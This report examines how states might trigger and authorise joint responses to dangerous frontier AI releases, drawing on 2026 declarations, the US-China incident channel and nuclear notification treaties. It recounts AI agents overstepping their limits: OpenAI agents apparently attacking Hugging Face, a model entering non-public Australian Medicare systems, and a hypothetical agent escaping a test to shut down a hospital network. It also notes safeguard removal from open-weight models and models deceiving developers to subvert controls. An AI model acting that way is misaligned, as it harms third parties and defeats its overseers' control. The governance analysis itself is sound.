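# How states could trigger and authorise a joint response to a dangerous AI model release

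## What a dangerous release is and what a joint response consists of

A joint response is action that several states take together, or separately under a shared agreement, after a dangerous release of a frontier AI model. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A release is dangerous if it gives users, or the model itself, the means to cause severe harm in more than one country. A model counts as released whether it is published, sold, stolen or leaked. The subject is a branch of international AI governance and draws on older arrangements for epidemics, oil shortages, arms control and collective defence.

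Two declarations from the autumn of 2026 show how much progress governments had made towards a joint response. In September, 22 political leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asked UN member states to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The text has no legal force, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds to later negotiation, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. On 9 November, France, a handful of other governments and ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The developers promised to set up ways of interrupting their models, and the signatories agreed to study a mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas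 para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The Paris Call is not binding either. The United States and China signed neither declaration. Google and Meta also did not sign the Paris Call, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

### How a model reaches its users

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces through training. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model, so whether a release can be undone depends largely on who has the file. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open. Fewer categories are enough for a joint response, but they should also include theft of the weights.

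- The developer can keep the file on its own servers and let the public send requests to it. It can then correct the model for everyone at once or switch it off, although it cannot take back answers that users already have.
- It can limit access to chosen testers or customers, often widening the circle in stages. It can then cut off any of them, or stop widening the circle while few people have used the model.
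- It can publish open weights, which anyone may download, run and alter. It can then stop offering the file, but it cannot recall the copies.
- A thief or a careless employee can let the file out. The developer can then repair its security and warn others, and it has no hold at all over the missing copy.

Open weights cause most of the difficulty. Developers train both closed and open models to refuse harmful requests, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that users can strip such safeguards from an open model far more easily. They can train it further on harmful examples, or delete the code that blocks harmful uses. A developer who later finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models "come with no undo button". Hosting sites can take a file down, which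 slows its spread but does not end it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest because the risk crosses borders and the release is irreversible.

Open releases also have benefits, which a joint response would destroy if it treated every one as an emergency. Bengio and colleagues write that open weights let poorer laboratories build on models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Outside researchers can look for flaws in the models, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Bengio and colleagues also estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, governments will have some months after testers first see a dangerous ability in a hosted model before it appears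 in a model that anyone can download. This is an overall estimate, though, and the gap could be quite different for any one dangerous ability.

Theft remains the more speculative route. Bengio and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, no theft of a model's weights had been publicly confirmed, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

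### The steps of a joint response

A joint response begins with **detection** of the danger. For most kinds of AI incident, the developer is almost the only party that can see trouble early, and it has the least incentive to report it. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this detection asymmetry. Once a model's weights are open, even the developer sees little, because the model runs on other people's machines. Detection then depends heavily on AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities, because testers can find an ability before anybody has used it.

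The **trigger** is the event or measurement that the parties to an agreement have chosen in advance to start a response. It could be a number of deaths, the theft of a model's weights, or a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that testers can measure. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Deciding where to set a capability threshold is difficult. Other thresholds use different measures. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computing used in training, and a risk threshold combines the probability of a harm with its size.

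**Determination** is the formal finding that the trigger has occurred. It is a separate step because test results can be disputed, and someone must have the standing to settle the dispute. Companies have mostly done this themselves. In 2025 Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview model had passed an early-warning line for help with cyberattacks, and that a version due within months might reach the critical level. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) welcomed the disclosure but objected that Google alone had decided how to determine the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and how to respond. This objection is stronger between states, because the government that makes the finding may be the home government of the developer or of its chief competitor.

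Then a person or body with the right to do so must permit or order particular measures. This is **authorisation**, which is easy to confuse with determination. Under the September proposal, for instance, states would meet if a threshold were crossed, but nothing in the text would oblige them to order any measures.

**Execution** means carrying out the measure, which falls to whoever has the legal power and the practical means. Depending on the measure, that could be the developer, a hosting site, a cloud company, a regulator or the police. A response may also leave the model alone and protect its likely targets, by warning power companies or repairing the software flaws that the model can exploit.

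The last step is **ending the measures**, which gets little attention and may be difficult. If a model is suspended on the developer's own servers, the suspension can end once the developer has repaired the model and testers have checked the repair. Copies of open weights persist, so emergency measures against them would continue indefinitely unless the agreement included an expiry date or a vote on renewal. Governments may well hesitate to take on an obligation with no clear end.

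At the fifth of these steps, execution, a state can have a duty to act but lack the power to do so. Suppose that two countries share a river, and that the upstream country has promised by treaty to hold water back whenever the gauge at the border passes six metres. One night the gauge reads seven. Nobody disputes the reading, and the minister signs the order within the hour. But the dam has only an overflow and no gates, so once the reservoir is full, nobody can stop the water from going over the top. The town downstream floods and the upstream country has broken its promise, although detection, trigger, determination and authorisation all worked.

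If the dam had gates but a private company owned them, and no law allowed the minister to give that company orders, the outcome that night might be the same. Parliament could have prevented this failure by passing a law, whereas fixing the dam without gates would have taken engineers and several years. In both cases the state has a binding commitment, which is a duty under international law to act or refrain from acting. An agreement about AI models could fail because a state lacks either the physical means or the legal power to comply, and a negotiator would want to know which.

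### Why rules for incidents can miss a release

An incident is something that has gone wrong, such as a breach, an injury, or a system escaping its operator's control. A release is the act of making a model available, and harm may follow the next day, a year later, or never. Most existing rules cover incidents, for decent reasons. Harm is comparatively easy to verify, and when a rule applies only after harm has occurred, the authorities don't receive a flood of reports about things that might have happened.

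A definition that requires harm is a problem when the dangerous act comes well before the harm. Gomez and colleagues examined two laws as they stood in April 2026. Under the European Union's AI Act, all four categories of "serious incident" require that harm has occurred, with a partial exception for infringements of fundamental rights. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier models, even the theft of a model's weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death, bodily injury or property damage. They found one SB 53 trigger that does not require confirmed harm, which applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls.

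A developer may know that its weights have been stolen but have no way to learn what the thief does with them. Gomez and colleagues therefore argue for acting before harm occurs when three conditions are all met: the time for useful intervention is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the source of the danger and the damage. Their public health precedent is the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require governments to report even a single case of smallpox because waiting for more cases would defeat the purpose of reporting.

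The 2026 declarations also emphasise incidents. The September signatories asked for shared reporting of "serious safety incidents". The early warnings promised in Paris concern "serious cyber and AI control incidents", as quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. A published model that nobody has yet misused does not fit either phrase well. The September passage on capability thresholds could cover such a model, if states ever agree on the thresholds.

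Such a release also doesn't fit neatly under "near miss", the term for an event that caused little or no harm but showed how severe harm could occur. In a clear example of a near miss from Gomez and colleagues, security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access credentials. Something had plainly gone wrong, but the people who found it happened to be benign. When a company publishes weights on purpose, nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has averted any harm.

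### A test case

In a hypothetical case, a company in country A publishes a new open-weight model on Monday. On Thursday, the AI security institute of country B finds that the model, with its safeguards removed, gives serious help with attacks on power grids. By then, copies are on servers in countries C and D. The government of A disputes the finding, and no grid has failed.

A may object in good faith. It might say that B's testers created the danger by removing the safeguards. That argument is weak, since a determined attacker would also remove them, and OpenAI reported a test of this sort on its own gpt-oss models. A better argument is that an attacker could already get the same help from older models, so the new one adds little danger. Specialists call this added danger marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that it is hard to estimate, and that a series of small increases, each acceptable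 alone, can add up to a large one.

Detection in this case took three days, which is quick, but almost every step after that is in doubt. If the agreed trigger is harm, it has not been met. If the trigger is a capability threshold, B's institute has a test result, but A will ask why that institute should decide whether the threshold has been crossed. The company cannot recall the files. C and D may have legal power over the servers on their soil, but not over a copy that someone has carried elsewhere on a disk.

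Gomez and colleagues propose a sequence of eight criteria that sorts incidents into three classes: "escalate", where states need to coordinate; "alert", where they should share information or lend expertise; and "discard". Three kinds of event go straight to "escalate" without proof of harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of weights, and a developer's loss of control. Help with attacking a power grid does not involve any of the listed weapons, and the weights were not stolen, because the company gave them away. One could argue that the company has lost control of the model, but that stretches the term. The case also fails the severity criterion, because there is no harm to measure. On a plain reading, it is classed as "alert" because of its cross-border reach, and states would exchange information while copies of the model multiplied. Gomez and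 colleagues tried the framework on ten cases, none of which was the publication of a model, and they acknowledge that other assessors might classify some of the cases differently.

### Four views and four questions

People who agree on the facts of such a case still disagree about what states should set up beforehand. Some think governments should warn each other quickly and let each decide for itself what to do, which is about as far as the Paris signatories went. Others want an international body with the authority to declare an emergency, and the September proposal for an institution that convenes states is a mild form of that idea. Others go further and want a treaty that obliges its members to act once the trigger occurs. Proposals for binding agreements, such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), take this approach.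 Opponents reject joint authority over AI altogether, as President Trump did when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would have no part in a "globalist scheme" to control it (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

They differ on four questions. Should harm, a test result, or the release itself trigger a response? Who decides that the trigger has occurred, and can a state in A's position block the decision? Do states keep promises of joint action when a response is needed and keeping them is expensive? Who, if anyone, can stop a model once the copies are in C and D?

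## The case for warning other governments and leaving each to decide

Under the most modest of the four views, states promise only to warn one another about dangerous models and serious incidents. A government that receives a warning reaches its own judgment and chooses its own measures under its own law. This view is closest to what governments had agreed by late 2026.

### Why rivals might agree to warn

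A duty to act would be a much heavier burden on governments than a duty to warn. The United States might have to shut down an American company's best model because Chinese testers had found something alarming in it, or China might have to do the same on the word of American testers. With a duty to warn, a government would only have to send a message and accept some embarrassment. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". When President Trump agreed to an AI alert system with President Xi Jinping in September 2026, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

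Warnings can also keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, escapes from a company's test in California and shuts down a hospital's network in Shanghai. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American servers. Without other information, they would reasonably suspect the US government, and their superiors might retaliate. A prompt message from Washington would give Beijing a reason to wait, and it could include details to check, such as when the company switched the agent off. The message would not prove that the intrusion was an accident, since a guilty government would send the same one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that he expects the two governments to focus on incidents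 that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital.

A warned government can often do something useful alone. In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that it alarmed both the US and Chinese governments. The US Treasury then worked with the country's 11 largest banks to repair weaknesses in their software, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained in The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. No foreign government had to agree first. When defenders can repair the systems under threat, a few days' notice may help more than a joint order that takes weeks to negotiate. Notice helps less against threats such as instructions for making a pathogen, because there is no software to repair.

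### From Woodside to Shenzhen

China and the United States took almost three years to agree on a warning channel. They held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in November 2023 at Woodside, California, where Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed serious about an emergency line. Four people who attended the next round, in Geneva in May 2024, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls. In Peru that November, the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, recalled urging the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they didn't seem particularly interested.

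Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos revived the idea before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said that month that he did not think there would be talks with China on AI if China were leading the race. His remark is a problem for supporters of the channel because it suggests that the United States might stop being willing to talk if it lost its lead.

On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal left out chip export controls, which had derailed the Geneva talks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue and set up a "bilateral communication channel", as CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*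 reported. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the American one refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. This is probably only a difference of vocabulary, but neither government defined the incidents any further.

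Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. On 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He gave no starting date and did not explain how alerts would work (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*,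 2026).

The choice of office matters because a warning that goes first to a trade official might take longer to reach national leaders. Economic officials did the preparatory work on early warning, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, and the American who speaks for the channel is a finance minister. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

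The governments had promised a further exchange in November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026) said they were expected to discuss the details of the channel that day. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's summary included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but the United States had not yet published a summary when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

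Bessent gave the most specific result, telling the television network CNBC on 20 November that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. None of these accounts gives a threshold, a responsible office or a starting date for the channel, and none describes a separate session of the new dialogue. The leaders exchanged views on AI in November as planned, but there is no public sign that they settled how the channel would work.

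The conversation at least went ahead despite a dispute over chips. The US Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In Geneva, chips had displaced every other subject. This is only slight evidence that keeping warnings separate from other disputes works, because both leaders also had a trade truce to protect.

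### The Paris Declaration

Ten days before the Shenzhen meeting, a different group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Declaration, also known as the Paris Call. The official text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains three commitments.

- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public repository.
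- Everyone in the AI industry is responsible according to their role. Developers will disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, while governments recognise that the law must make clear who answers for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
- The signatories will share information, report incidents and set up early warning systems. Governments will also offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

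The third commitment comes closest to a joint response. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential to prevent cascading systemic risks and to formulate collective responses to emerging threats". However, they did not agree on who would formulate these responses, and nobody has to take part in them. In the next passage, they are even more cautious and only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

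They might share a wide range of things, though, including serious cyber and AI control incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". A worrying test result or the theft of a model's weights could count as such a signal, before anybody has been hurt. Most legal definitions of an incident are narrower.

Developers also pledged to build in ways of shutting down any model they still control, including one in training or used only inside the company. The pledge therefore does not cover copies of open weights on other people's computers. For open models, the developers acknowledged that users might remove safeguards and that it is important to address this risk, but they promised no particular measure. They promised only to have a means of shutdown, and no company undertook to use it at a foreign government's request.

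Nine governments signed the declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. So did nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Press reports gave other totals. BetaKit counted ten companies and reported that the declaration remained open to new signatories. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to share warnings within a group that does not include their own government. The US government has separately agreed to a channel with China, which no company has joined.

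Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to anything in the declaration. But he said it had no means of enforcement and no regulators to follow up, and that voluntary standards had not worked before. A supporter could reply that the signatories committed to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities, so each country could enforce the standards through its own law. The supporter could add that a warning system needs less enforcement than a ban, because a government that wants to receive warnings has a reason to send them.

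This reply is stronger for governments than for companies. Governments expect to deal with each other for decades, and one that gives a warning may need one next time. A company that reports its own failure gives regulators and competitors something to use against it, and may get nothing in return. National authorities can enforce the standards only where they exist and have the power to inspect.

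### What the nuclear precedents required

The closest model for a duty to warn is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states negotiated after the Soviet government failed to tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted the accident on the evening of 28 April, after workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden had detected radiation that did not come from their own reactors. States had adopted the convention by September.

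The Convention's trigger has three parts, none of which requires anyone to have been harmed. There must be an accident involving facilities or activities under a state's jurisdiction or control. Radioactive material must have escaped, or be likely to. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of doing so, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

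The state must then notify "forthwith" the countries that are or may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear safety and inspections. It must give the nature, time and location of the accident, and then whatever it knows about the cause, the likely course of the release and any protective measures. Each member also names a contact point that others can reach at any hour. The Convention thus specifies which events count, what a government must report and whom to call, all of which Washington and Beijing left open.

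The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident leaves the response to the states that receive the warning. After Chernobyl, neighbouring countries in Europe imposed different restrictions on contaminated food, and nothing in the Convention would stop them from doing so again. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) passes on information and offers help but cannot order an evacuation.

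The Convention also lets the reporting state judge whether a release could matter to other states, and it sets no numerical threshold. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance, but no government reported an accident. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017* (Masson et al., 2019) traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were too small to endanger health, so a government could have argued in any case that it had no duty to report, even though neighbouring states wanted to know what had happened.

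Rivals have accepted such duties even at the height of an arms race. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union set up the first hotline, a direct teletype link, because messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in what both governments called a mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft leaving a US carrier were going only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders who saw the aircraft on radar would have had to guess their purpose.

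A hotline only carries the messages that leaders choose to send. In 1971 the two countries went further and agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon also had to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. Even these enemies therefore accepted a duty to act, though only on their own weapons. A similar rule for AI would require a government to warn its rival and stop the runaway system at home, which is more than Trump and Xi announced.

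A government that has agreed to a channel may still refuse to answer. On 4 February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defence chiefs. China declined. It had already suspended military talks on safety at sea in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Those talks did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. Both times, Beijing refused to talk in order to show its displeasure, when the risk of misunderstanding was higher than usual. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that an AI incident channel could stay useful in tense periods. He thought that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected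 sensitive information.

### Who knew what in two incidents of 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents show how much time a warning system might save and where delays would arise. The first was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download.

- On 11–13 July, the attack took place.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed it.
- On 20 July, OpenAI found that a group of its own agents had probably carried it out.
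- On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside organisations published reports on what had happened.

These dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and coverage in Fortune. For the first week after the attack, the victim knew that someone had broken in, but the developer had not yet traced the intrusion to its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have called Washington on 16 July and received an honest denial, which Washington would have had to retract four days later. Even a working hotline could then have made matters worse, because Beijing might well have taken the correction as proof that Washington had lied.

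The second incident began in June, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise and that it had no evidence of access to records tied to individual patients. The Australian government learned of it in September. Australia is a close ally of the United States, so rivalry does not explain the gap of about three months. OpenAI was slow either to notice the incident, which better monitoring would help with, or to report it, which a legal deadline would help with. A hotline between Washington and Canberra would have helped only if OpenAI had first told Washington.

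### Why governments need reports from companies first

Under the nuclear agreements, the government that had to warn others either owned or licensed the dangerous facility or weapon. The Soviet state ran Chernobyl, and armies keep count of their warheads. Private companies run frontier models, however, and a government may not know that a model has caused an incident abroad. Triolo told VOA that before Washington and Beijing could agree on a threshold for telling each other about serious incidents, they would therefore need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report them. He also expected both governments to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions.

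China has part of such a system. Its national emergency response plan, revised in early 2025, includes AI security among the risks that officials must monitor and prepare for, alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. Separate cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within one hour. Together these give Chinese officials a channel for reporting problems. But an AI developer whose model causes problems abroad may not count as an operator of critical infrastructure, and the emergency plan does not specify when officials should inform a foreign government.

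California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fifteen days may be reasonable for a regulator who wants an accurate account, but it is far too long for a government that has to explain an intrusion to a nuclear-armed rival. The report also goes to the state rather than the US federal government. The two purposes may need separate reports, with a short, early one that is allowed to contain errors and a full one later. The Convention works roughly this way, requiring only the basic facts in the first notification.

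Even under a reporting law, developers could not report what they had failed to notice, as OpenAI's first week shows. Governments would also need to hear from victims and from the security companies that investigate break-ins, and to compare those reports with what developers told them. The Paris signatories came close to this when they listed exchanges between companies and governments, between governments, and between AI companies, but they have not yet built such a system.

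### The test case under this arrangement

In the test case, country B's AI security institute found on Thursday that an open-weight model from country A gives serious help with attacks on power grids. Much like Sweden in 1986, B has detected a danger that began in another country. A duty modelled on the Early Notification Convention would fall on A, which disputes the finding. If A and B were the United States and China, their channel might not oblige either of them to send anything. Bessent described it as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models, but B would be reporting on A's model.

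The Paris Declaration fits better, if all four countries have signed it. B could treat the test result as a precursor signal and share it that evening. The full test record would be the best way to convince A, but it would also be a guide to attacking power grids, so B would probably send only a summary. A would answer that older models give the same help, and C and D would have to choose whom to believe with little evidence.

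Suppose C believes B, warns its grid operators on Friday and orders companies on its territory to take the files down. D has few testers of its own and decides to wait. If A turns out to be right, this is a good outcome, because only C has lost access to a useful model and D's researchers can keep working with it. A joint order would have wrongly cut off the other states as well.

If B is right, its grid and C's will be better defended within a week than they would otherwise have been. If B's grid fails the following month, its government will know that a criminal using a downloaded copy of the model could have caused the failure, and will be slower to blame A. But a criminal could still download the model from a server in D at any time that month.

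## The case for an international body that declares an emergency

In the test case, country D kept hosting the model because it had few testers and could not tell whether A or B was right. Supporters of an emergency body want to spare countries like D from guessing. They propose that states set up a standing institution that examines the evidence, determines whether a model has crossed an agreed threshold, and calls its members together if it has. The states would still authorise and carry out any response, so no international official could order a government to take a model down.

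### What a declaration adds to a warning

When a single government issues a warning, the states that receive it will wonder what that government stands to gain. B, for example, may have a company that competes with the developer in A. A standing body with its own testers, or with testers on loan from several countries, would be harder to accuse of self-interest. Its finding would give C and D a common set of facts, although they could still disagree about what to do.

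A declaration can also set deadlines for members to respond. Suppose they had agreed to meet within three days of a declaration and to tell each other within ten days what they had done. D's cabinet might prefer to wait until after a budget vote, but it would have to send someone to the meeting with an answer.

An international declaration would also give ministers political cover. If C's minister orders a popular model off the country's servers, local companies will complain, A may threaten tariffs, and the opposition will say that the minister panicked on the word of a foreign government. The minister can defend the order more easily by pointing to a finding by a body that A belongs to. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the London research institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue from earlier crises that leaders can justify a wider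 range of measures once people see an incident as a shared international threat.

Public declarations carry risks that private warnings don't. If the body announced that an open-weight model was dangerous, criminals would learn which file to download. The body could alert hosting sites and power companies first and publish a few days later, but if dozens of governments knew, the finding might leak before then. Some governments might also wait for a declaration when they would otherwise have acted at once. C took the files down on Friday because of B's warning alone, but if a standing body had existed, C might have waited for the official tests to finish. After two or three false alarms, ministers would stop hurrying to meetings, and a body worried about losing credibility in this way might declare an emergency too late.

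### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their proposal on 21 September 2026. The text, which the Finnish president's office published that day, contains three requests.

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
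- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

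The 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times noted that Britain, France, the United States and China were missing. Russia was also absent, so none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council endorsed the Call at its launch. Britain and France signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later. This might mean that they preferred warnings to thresholds, or only that France preferred to support its own event.

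The signatories left the thresholds to negotiation, along with who would determine that a model had crossed one, how members would vote, and what they would owe one another after the meeting. For D, the most important of these gaps is who would make the determination. D would get the independent finding it lacked if the institution ran or checked the tests itself, but not if it only called a meeting whenever a government announced that a threshold had been crossed. The phrase "enable verification" could describe either role.

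UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call, according to Hindustan Times. He had told reporters on 16 September that countries needed a shared understanding of when increasingly powerful systems might require stronger safeguards. He also favoured an international summit on AI "at the right moment", but thought there was no time to prepare one for the following week's General Assembly, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that by 24 November he was asking the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate risks, and a multilateral framework for managing those risks under independent oversight.

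Guterres wants governments to build on the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country has a voice, and on the UN's 40-member scientific panel, which published a preliminary report in July 2026. The panel could help define thresholds, but its work is writing reports, and it would need a different kind of staff to test a model over a weekend.

The Security Council had already discussed AI on 23 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed its members, according to the Associated Press, and the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio was also due to speak, according to Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says*. The Council met on AI twice that autumn without any threshold to trigger the meetings. It can also order binding measures, unless a permanent member vetoes them. States can evidently convene when they want to,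 but they have much less practice at producing a technical finding that rivals would accept. A new institution would have to justify itself mainly by producing such findings.

### Proposals before and alongside the Call

Two years earlier, Chinese and Western scientists had made a more ambitious proposal at the third meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in Venice in September 2024. They recommended "emergency preparedness agreements" between states and an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together. The body would make sure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures, including "tripwires" and a register of models. Experts and safety authorities would draw up contingency plans. In time, states could enforce the rules on one another, for instance by closing their markets to states that did not comply. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public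 Good* prints the recommendations in full.

The Venice group also proposed early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability suggesting that a model is close to a red line. The red lines include a model copying itself without human help and a model enabling someone to build weapons of mass destruction. A model that passed a threshold would face stricter checks in its developer's country. The government there could forbid further training or deployment until independent experts had approved the developer's safety case, a documented argument that the system is very unlikely to cause harm.

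Under the Call, a crossed threshold leads to a meeting of states, perhaps after the model is already out, whereas under the Venice plan it could delay the release. This is a large advantage for open weights, because before release the company still has the only copies. But the plan depends on the developer's home government to do the checking, and in the test case A's government does not think there is a problem. The scientists seem to have expected early responses to be national. Fortune (2024) reported that they wanted each country to have an authority for AI incidents within its borders, and that these authorities would cooperate.

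Some support for a central UN role comes from Chinese institutions. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) led a study, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and several British and German universities. It proposes a global safety framework centred on the UN and criticises export controls for reducing the scope for cooperation. It also reports that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, or more than 20 a day. Most of these would fall outside an emergency body's remit, but a body with a low threshold would spend its time on deepfakes and privacy complaints.

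Canada has promoted a smaller body. Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested in September 2026 creating an AI board similar to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed this "technology stability board" with his counterparts in the G7, a group of large advanced economies, on 22 September. The board would evaluate models before release to check that they do what their makers intend, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

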